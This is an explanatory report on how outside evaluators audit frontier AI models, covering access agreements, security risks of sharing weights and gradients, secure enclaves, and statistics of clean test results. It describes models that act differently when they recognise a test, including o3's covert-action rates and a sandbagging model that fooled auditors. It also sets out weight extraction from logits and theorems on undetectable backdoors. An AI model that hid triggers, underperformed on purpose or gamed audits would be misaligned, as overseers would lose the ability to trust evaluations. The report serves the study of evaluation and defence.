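| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | In the first stage: selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems, researchers, and tools and compute for its own tests | Two reports |
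| Goodfire | Are training runs going wrong, and how can OpenAI fix them? | "Model internals", analysed with Goodfire's own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run? | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts from training and evaluation, and monitoring records | Under the general terms |
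| Transluce, six weeks | How good are OpenAI's own alignment evaluations? | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |

These lists mention model internals only for Goodfire, and gradients for none of the four assessors. It is unclear from the description whether Goodfire's researchers may change activations or run backward passes. Goodfire's work also looks the least like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI researchers, who will use them to improve their models, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work.

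Apollo Research asks whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Access to internals could help detect it, since a check based only on transcripts could miss subversive reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's researchers found signs in a model's activations that it suspected it was being tested, even when its written output never mentioned a test.

Transluce can use some of its own tools on the models and can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce has promised to report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, so readers should learn whether OpenAI granted any request for activations or gradients. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce but covers its computing costs, and OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will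 also receive the unredacted findings.

The publication terms are looser than those OpenAI described a year earlier. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications, and its sample contract required written approval. Apollo Research now has to accept redactions of confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can also explain how redactions limit its conclusions.

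Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so.

### Did OpenAI deliver what it promised?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. Apollo Research had called for employee-equivalent access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), while its agreement provides for "scoped rules of access".

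Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the outside assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

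Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilot but considers it a retreat from Altman's pledge, which seems right based on the published terms. It is less clear that the missing access would include gradients. Von Arx's complaints are about conversations and messages, where an auditor can find signs of a problem that no test was designed to find. Those records are probably more useful than gradients for many questions about how a company uses its models.

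Still, the agreements give evaluators more than they used to get. In 2025, OpenAI by default gave outside testers models that were public or ready for release. It also gave them earlier checkpoints, models with fewer safeguards or raw chains of thought when it judged that a test needed them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR its most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. Each company then decided how much of that information METR could disclose.

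### The European Code of Practice

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, asks for outside evaluation. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to have independent external evaluators test their models. According to the encyclopedia article of the same name, a company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

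The first exemption could apply to models with the kinds of failure that interpretability is meant to find. Comparable benchmark scores are part of the case for calling two models similarly safe. A model with a hidden trigger behaves normally on ordinary tests, so it could match a safe model's scores.

### Why do developers hold back?

Developers' published reasons for limiting access concern confidential information in general. Anthropic says that some of this information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, asserts that model providers will not give evaluators access to internal computations, because this risks exposing trade secrets. That claim is too strong if Goodfire analyses internals at OpenAI as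 planned. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) also notes that evaluators for some high-stakes tests receive weights, which they use for probing and steering, but that these evaluators tend to have close relationships with the developer.

Giving outside evaluators a copy of a model's weights is a security risk. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight fits in 16 gigabytes, and anyone who copies the file has the model permanently. Even an honest auditor could leak it through a badly secured laptop. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists theft, manipulation and data leaks as dangers of remote evaluation, and includes states among the possible attackers.

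Outside access also takes up staff time. After running a secure test of a Google model, Trask and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck had shifted from computing to legal agreements, code review and coordination between people. An audit with gradients would probably need more review, because the auditor's code does more than send prompts.

The software that serves a model to customers is another obstacle. It only runs forward passes, so it can discard most intermediate values once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs those values again. The 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier estimates has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. If the software keeps 15 vectors of that width per layer and token, a 100-token prompt takes about 0.4 gigabytes, which fits easily on a GPU. A 100,000-token transcript of an agent at work takes about 400 gigabytes, several times the memory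 of a large GPU. Storing only the residual stream between layers and recomputing the rest cuts this to about 26 gigabytes, but requires roughly one more forward pass.

This explains why a developer can't switch on gradients in its commercial interface. It is a weaker reason for refusing evaluators gradients altogether, since the developer trained the model with software that runs backward passes. Ordinary interfaces don't return activations either, so letting evaluators read them also takes engineering work.

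### What logits give away

Developers have good reason to be wary of even modest access. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* showed in 2024 that outsiders could recover part of a commercial model from its next-token scores. In the notation used so far, the logits are $xW_U$, the product of the model's final vector $x$, which has $h$ numbers, and the unembedding matrix. An attacker collects the logits for $n$ prompts and stacks them into a matrix:

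$$Z = XW_U .$$

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the model's width $h$ is 4,096. Each row of $Z$ has 50,000 numbers, but every row is a linear combination of the same 4,096 rows of $W_U$. After about 4,096 varied prompts, each new row is a linear combination of the earlier ones. The attacker can count the independent rows to learn the model's width, which the developer may have kept secret.

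The same calculation recovers $W_U$ itself, except for an unknown change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$XW_U = (XA)(A^{-1}W_U),$$

so the logits alone can't distinguish $W_U$ from $A^{-1}W_U$. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini and colleagues, 2024) used this on two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and recovered the whole matrix for each for under $20. An interface that returns every logit was only the starting point. The researchers also worked out how to reconstruct the logits when an interface returns log-probabilities for just the top few tokens.

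The attack recovers only the last matrix, which in this example has about 205 million parameters, or 2.6% of an 8-billion-parameter model. The layers below it are harder to recover from outputs alone because they contain nonlinear steps, but access to activations removes much of that difficulty.

### Are gradients riskier than activations?

An auditor who records the input $x$ and output $y$ of a linear step $y = xW$ at enough token positions can solve for the weights $W$. In the 8-billion-parameter example, the first matrix of an MLP turns 4,096 numbers into 16,384, so it has about 67 million weights. In exact arithmetic, 4,096 linearly independent recordings are enough to recover them, and 41 prompts of 100 tokens could supply that many. Rounding errors would raise the number, but an auditor who can record both sides of every linear step can still extract the weights from a modest amount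 of data.

Gradients provide the same sort of equation in reverse:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial y}\,W^{\mathsf T}.$$

Recovering this matrix takes four times as many pairs of gradients as pairs of activations, because each pair of gradients gives 4,096 equations instead of 16,384. For the MLP's second matrix, which maps 16,384 numbers back to 4,096, activations need four times as many recordings as gradients. A developer that returns activations from every step in the model therefore can't protect its weights by refusing gradients.

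The comparison changes if the auditor can record the residual stream at only one layer. Activations there depend on the layers below, while the gradient depends on the layers above, so adding gradients exposes a part of the model that the recordings don't cover. At the last layer, the gradient of one token's logit with respect to $x$ is exactly that token's column of $W_U$, so it reveals those weights directly.

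An auditor with write access can already get this information, only more slowly, by estimating the gradient at one activation with the 4,097 forward passes calculated earlier. Withholding the backward pass therefore only slows the auditor down, which helps a developer very little unless they also limit the number of queries.

A developer could refuse to export gradients for the weights and still let an auditor survey every component, because attribution patching needs gradients only for the activations. If the auditor records one vector per layer and token, those gradients take up about 26 megabytes for a 100-token prompt, as much as the activations themselves. Either recording would match the size of the model's weights after about 610 such prompts. Gradients for the weights reach that size, 16 gigabytes, with a single prompt.

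These calculations show what an auditor could extract in principle, but a real attack on a large model would face noise, rounding and unknown details of the architecture. The calculations are a better argument for limiting how much data leaves the developer's premises than for banning gradients specifically.

Gradients carry one risk that recorded activations don't, because they make it easier to search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. If a list of such prompts leaked, they would work on the public version until the developer fixed it. This is a reason to control who sees the results of a gradient-guided search, but prompts that auditors find by hand pose the same problem on a smaller scale.

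### Using a model without taking it away

The simplest compromise is for auditors to work on site at the AI developer. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called this the preferred format for evaluation but said it was not yet feasible. By the following autumn, METR staff were working at Anthropic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that such arrangements allow deeper access under stronger security controls. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

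The risk of theft is a much weaker reason to withhold gradients from auditors embedded at the developer than from those working through a remote connection. An embedded auditor could run attribution patching on the developer's computers and leave with only a ranking of the top 1,000 components, which takes a few kilobytes. The weights and raw gradients could stay on those computers.

A developer can also run the sensitive experiment itself. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI used adversarial fine-tuning to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. OpenAI said few organisations outside the major labs had the infrastructure to repeat this work, so it invited outside assessors to review the methods and results instead. Their recommendations changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected others. The assessors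 could find flaws in the experiment but still depended on OpenAI to run it honestly.

Secure hardware offers a way to reduce that dependence. Trask and colleagues used it for what they call a double-blind evaluation, in which the developer never sees the test prompts and the evaluator never sees the weights. The test runs in an enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory with keys that even the owner of the machine can't read. The procedure has five main steps:

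1. One party starts the enclave, and both ask it for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. Each party checks that the fingerprint matches software it trusts.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and the test code.
4. Each party reviews the other's code, parts of which may be hidden if the enclave can confirm that those parts call only approved functions that send nothing out.
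5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results.

In the pilot, Google loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers subjects such as weapons and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. The researchers reported less than 5% extra computation.

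The protection was incomplete because an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would still have had to trust it at two points. Google couldn't rebuild the model's software from open-source parts alone, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google had inspected. Google's own services also signed and verified the report used to check the enclave. The model was a small one from 2025, and larger models would need enclaves that span many machines.

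This pilot used only prompts and outputs. A backward pass is ordinary computation, so an enclave could run one in principle. Code review would then become more important, because the two parties would have to make sure the auditor's program couldn't hide pieces of the weights in its results.

The ICML proposal, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, would give evaluators signals from inside a model without revealing its raw parameters. It would combine secure hardware with a standard interface for these signals, and a controlled export system would limit how much an evaluator could extract. The proposal describes the hardware as ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

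NDIF, the remote service described earlier, already gives its users both activations and gradients. But it hosts open-weight models, so a user who extracted the weights through NDIF would gain nothing they couldn't download.

| Arrangement | What the outsider can do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site assessment | Whatever the agreement allows | METR's team has started at Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to a first phase |
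| Review of the developer's experiment | Check methods and results | OpenAI has used it for gpt-oss |
| Double-blind evaluation | Send secret prompts and grade the outputs | Google has run it on one closed model |
| NDIF | Record and change activations, compute gradients | Researchers use it on open-weight models |
| Secure hardware with an interface to internals | Receive signals from inside a closed model | The hardware exists, but the interface is only a design |

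## What can an evaluator claim at each level of access?

Even with text access alone, an evaluator who can reproduce a harmful behaviour can claim that it exists. If the evaluator finds no harmful behaviour, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was. Access to activations and fine-tuning can improve the search, but no kind of access, including gradients, currently lets an evaluator prove that a large language model has no hidden trigger.

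### What a clean result proves

Suppose an evaluator sends $n$ independent prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 3,000 prompts, the limit is 0.1%. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to also ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were.

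A failure rate of 0.1% could still mean 10,000 failures a day in a product with 10 million daily conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that tests can miss failures even when the prompts resemble real use, because real use involves far more queries. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million prompts without a failure.

The limit also holds only for prompts like those sampled, and only if the samples are independent. An evaluator who collects 100 replies to each of 30 prompts has 3,000 replies but has tested only 30 situations. The limit is almost useless for ruling out hidden triggers. If the trigger is one of the $10^{15}$ three-token phrases possible with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 3,000 random guesses have a 3-in-a-trillion chance of including it.

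Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one trial produces harm if the model is risky, and $q_0$ the chance if its risk is acceptable. After $n$ clean trials, the evaluator should multiply the odds that the model is risky by

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n .$$

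With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, $\Lambda$ is 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it is 0.77, which is hardly any evidence.

Kaur concludes that for common harms, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If the model failed on 1% of prompts, the evaluator would expect about five failures in 520, so seeing only one also favours a rate below 1%. For the question of whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, one reproduced failure practically settles it, while a clean result is very weak evidence that it can't.

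The formula also shows why better tools matter more than extra prompts. If a search would succeed on 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single search that finds nothing cuts the odds that the model is risky to a ninth of their previous value. Kaur estimates that an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to achieve the same reduction for a harm with a 0.1% rate. A search that succeeds equally often on both kinds of model provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

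Evaluators can estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ by testing their tools on models with known problems. Microsoft's backdoor scanner missed 5 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed harmful reply, and flagged none of 13 clean models. A clean scan would therefore cut the odds of such a backdoor to about an eighth of what they were before the scan, but only for backdoors similar to those in the test.

### Estimating a rate that is too low to observe

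Logits let an evaluator estimate some failure rates far below $3/n$. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, exaggerate whatever fine-tuning suppressed until failures become common, then calculate back to the normal rate. They need next-token probabilities from the model before fine-tuning, $M$, and after it, $N$. For each possible next token $u$, they compute

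$$\log p_\alpha(u) = \log p_M(u) + \alpha\big[\log p_M(u)-\log p_N(u)\big] - \log Z ,$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the original, and higher values reverse the fine-tuning further. The method has three steps:

1. Generate replies at several values of $\alpha$, without labelling them. Measure how far the probabilities have moved from those of $M$, and use this to choose a value $\alpha^*$ where failures should be frequent but not yet close to 100%.
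2. Generate about 1,000 replies at $\alpha^*$ and label the failures.
3. Use the token probabilities of the failed replies to calculate $s$, the rate at which the logarithm of the failure rate $P$ changes with $\alpha$. Then extend the line back to the fine-tuned model:

$$P(-1) \approx P(\alpha^*)\,e^{-(\alpha^*+1)s}.$$

One test measured how often Qwen3-8B writes code that leaks information about a password through its running time. At $\alpha^*=4.5$, 124 of 1,024 replies failed. If $s$ were 1.5, the estimated failure rate for the fine-tuned model would be about 3 in 100,000.

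For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. The method uses only forward passes and works for rates down to about 1 in 100,000, where direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands of replies. But the evaluator has to know which failure to look for and which prompts might cause it, and the developer has to provide the earlier model. An estimate for ordinary prompts would not account for a trigger that never appears in them.

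### Is access to outputs enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that an evaluator who sees only a model's text can't audit it rigorously, because no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. Such an evaluator also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. And when a language model explains its decisions, the explanation often doesn't match its reasoning.

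Attacks can also change a model's activations instead of its prompts. Some failures are easier to cause this way, so an evaluator can be more confident in a model that withstands these attacks than in one that has withstood only prompt attacks. Attacks on activations usually rely on gradients, but an evaluator who can edit activations can try a weaker version with ready-made steering vectors.

The argument about finite queries applies to deeper access too. An evaluator can record activations on only a limited number of prompts, and a gradient describes the model only near the input used to compute it. Casper and colleagues answer that a thorough understanding of a model's mechanisms could support predictions about whole classes of inputs, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale. For now, deeper access can make a search more likely to succeed but can't make it exhaustive.

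Others have argued that testing outputs is better than looking inside. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but they accept that some attacks using only outputs are competitive on language models, including large-scale sampling, reinforcement learning and prompts written by people. The best tool in AuditBench also worked only by sampling text. The case for relying on outputs is therefore fairly strong for finding failures, but much weaker for explaining them. Gradient-based attacks can also find nonsense strings that a person would be very unlikely to try.

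Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that if a model recognizes tests and behaves better in them, sending more test prompts repeats the same error. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers had to edit the model's written reasoning, which ordinary interfaces don't allow, but they didn't need activations. The argument for access to activations is that a model may recognize a test without saying so, which Anthropic has detected in its own models.

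Apollo Research recommends three things:

- **Minimum access.** Evaluators should get raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations.
- **Steerable endpoints.** If a developer uses steering vectors to suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.
- **Parity.** Outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access that the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

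The minimum list doesn't include gradients, so a developer could provide everything on it without giving evaluators access to them. The post mentions gradients only when describing what counts as adequate access for a company's own evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice. The parity rule, however, would cover gradients if the developer's own evaluations had relied on them.

Parity with the internal team seems a sensible standard because it avoids arguments about which tools are useful in general. But an evaluator can't enforce it without knowing what the internal team used. An evaluator with a steerable endpoint must also trust the steering vector if they can't inspect it or compare it with others, since the vector might change more than the model's awareness of tests.

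### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier that no efficient algorithm can detect through queries. They use digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the public key can check. The altered classifier treats one part of its input as a message $m$ and another part as a signature $\sigma$. If the original classifier $h$ answers 1 or −1, the altered one answers

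$$\tilde h(m,\sigma)=\begin{cases}-h(m,\sigma) & \text{if the signature is valid}\\ \;\;\,h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The trainer can flip any answer by signing the input. Anyone without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

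An auditor with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, but no efficient method, with or without gradients, could find a working trigger.

For some simple models, the backdoor stays hidden even from an auditor who has all the weights and training data. One example is a network with a single hidden layer of cosines:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

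Honest training draws the vectors $g_i$ at random and sets only the weights $w_i$. In a simplified version of the attack, the dishonest trainer instead chooses random-looking $g_i$ whose dot product with a secret vector $s$ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to any input then flips the sign of every cosine, and therefore the answer. Distinguishing these vectors from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. A similar proof for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons assumes that finding a densely connected group hidden in a random graph is hard.

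Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended full-access undetectability to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The later layers never stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

If the first layer compresses the input enough, even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor distinguish honest from backdoored models. This backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could disguise one as the other, but it doesn't switch on a behaviour of the attacker's choice. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that people without the cosine backdoor's secret can find input changes that work even better, a weakness Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to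 them.

Neither of these full-access proofs covers an ordinary language model, in which training changes every layer, including the first. Another proof covers some language models, but it requires even models without backdoors to contain deliberately scrambled programs, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical. The theorems rule out a universal backdoor test, but they don't show that any current chatbot contains an undetectable backdoor.

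### Can a defender cope without finding the trigger?

An evaluator could check each input as it arrives instead of searching the model in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which the attacker must make a backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender has the full model and must decide whether a given input is that trigger. The paper proves that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general circuits of practical size.

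*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for the way researchers usually plant backdoors in language models. If information about the trigger enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the attacker can't protect it as well as a secret key would. For example, when an attacker has trained a model to recognize triggers from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with the starting model, the attacker's training procedure and 1,000 examples of the same kind can train another model that recognizes the triggers.

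The defender also needs labelled examples of working triggers, which an auditor searching for an unknown trigger doesn't have. Kaneko says that the theorem concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The theorem would probably help more after an incident than before a release.

An evaluator can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers, wrapping around at some maximum, and gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program compute $x+u$, then $y-u$, then the sum of the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common result gives the correct sum. An attacker who had corrupted the answer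 for $x$ and $y$ would gain nothing, because the program almost never receives that pair.

Similar proofs exist for models whose correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple rules, and the methods need only queries. But no one knows how to work out the right reply to a request for legal advice by combining replies to random prompts, so these methods don't carry over to chatbots.

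### Do the activations come from the deployed model?

An evaluator also has to know that the tested model is the one customers use. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) describes how a provider could use a cheaper substitute for some requests, or recognize likely audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Text alone may not reveal the difference. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's replies from those of a version with less precise weights were right only about half the time. Log-probabilities allow a stronger check, but a provider that recognized an audit could take those from the genuine model too.

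The most sensitive checks compare the provider's results with a trusted copy of the model. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider sent compressed activations and the verifier recomputed them. This detected a version with 4-bit weights almost perfectly from only two output tokens. *API-TAIL* (2026) requires only text from the provider, but its verifier also has to run the claimed model. An outside evaluator of a closed model usually has no copy to run.

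Matching activations don't prove that the model wrote the text. A provider could write a harmless reply by other means, run the genuine model on it and send the resulting activations. *DiFR* addresses this with a second method, in which the provider and verifier use the same random seed. They then choose the same token more than 98% of the time, which leaves little room for text written by other means.

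Without a trusted copy, an evaluator with write access could still test whether activations are consistent with the outputs. They would record the residual stream at one layer for every token of a prompt, then insert those activations at the same layer in a run on another prompt of the same length. The later layers would receive the same input in both runs, so they should produce the original logits, apart from rounding error. If the developer had filtered out information that the later layers use, the logits would probably change. The test would not detect filtering of information that those layers ignore, and a substitute model would pass because its activations are consistent with its own outputs. A developer who controls the server could also fake the results, so a suspicious evaluator would need to work on site or use secure hardware.

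A model can behave differently after an audit even if its weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can change system prompts, filters, tools or the rules for choosing between models. An evaluator should therefore state the model version, configuration and dates to which a finding applies. At the lowest of their four assurance levels, auditors mostly accept the company's statements. From the second level up, auditors check that the model they test is the deployed one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors do.

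### Which access does each claim require?

Evaluators should be especially careful when claiming that a model lacks a capability, because a low score can result from poor prompting or deliberate underperformance. Fine-tuning on correct solutions is a stronger test, and in the sandbagging game it exposed a model that had fooled the auditors. Even then, a better method might still bring out the capability, so the evaluator should state how hard they tried, for example by reporting that the score stayed low after training on 500 solutions.

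None of the claims below requires the developer to hand over gradients, though gradients can speed up the search for a component or a trigger.

| Claim | Least access needed | What would strengthen the claim | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful behaviour exists | Text outputs | Reproducing it in the deployed product | How often it happens in real use |
| A known failure is rarer than a stated rate | Text outputs | Logits before and after fine-tuning, for very low rates | Prompts unlike those tested |
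| The model represents some information | Read access | Tests on new kinds of text | Whether the model uses the information |
| A component causes a behaviour | Write access | Several replacement values, and patching in both directions | Backup components and other prompts |
| A capability is absent | Fine-tuning, for a claim limited to the methods tried | More training, and a version with fewer safeguards | Better ways of bringing out the capability |
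| No trigger exists | No level is enough | Several kinds of search, plus the weights and training data | Triggers that the searches can't reach |
| The findings apply to the deployed model | On-site checks, secure hardware or a trusted copy | Continuous monitoring | Changes after the audit |
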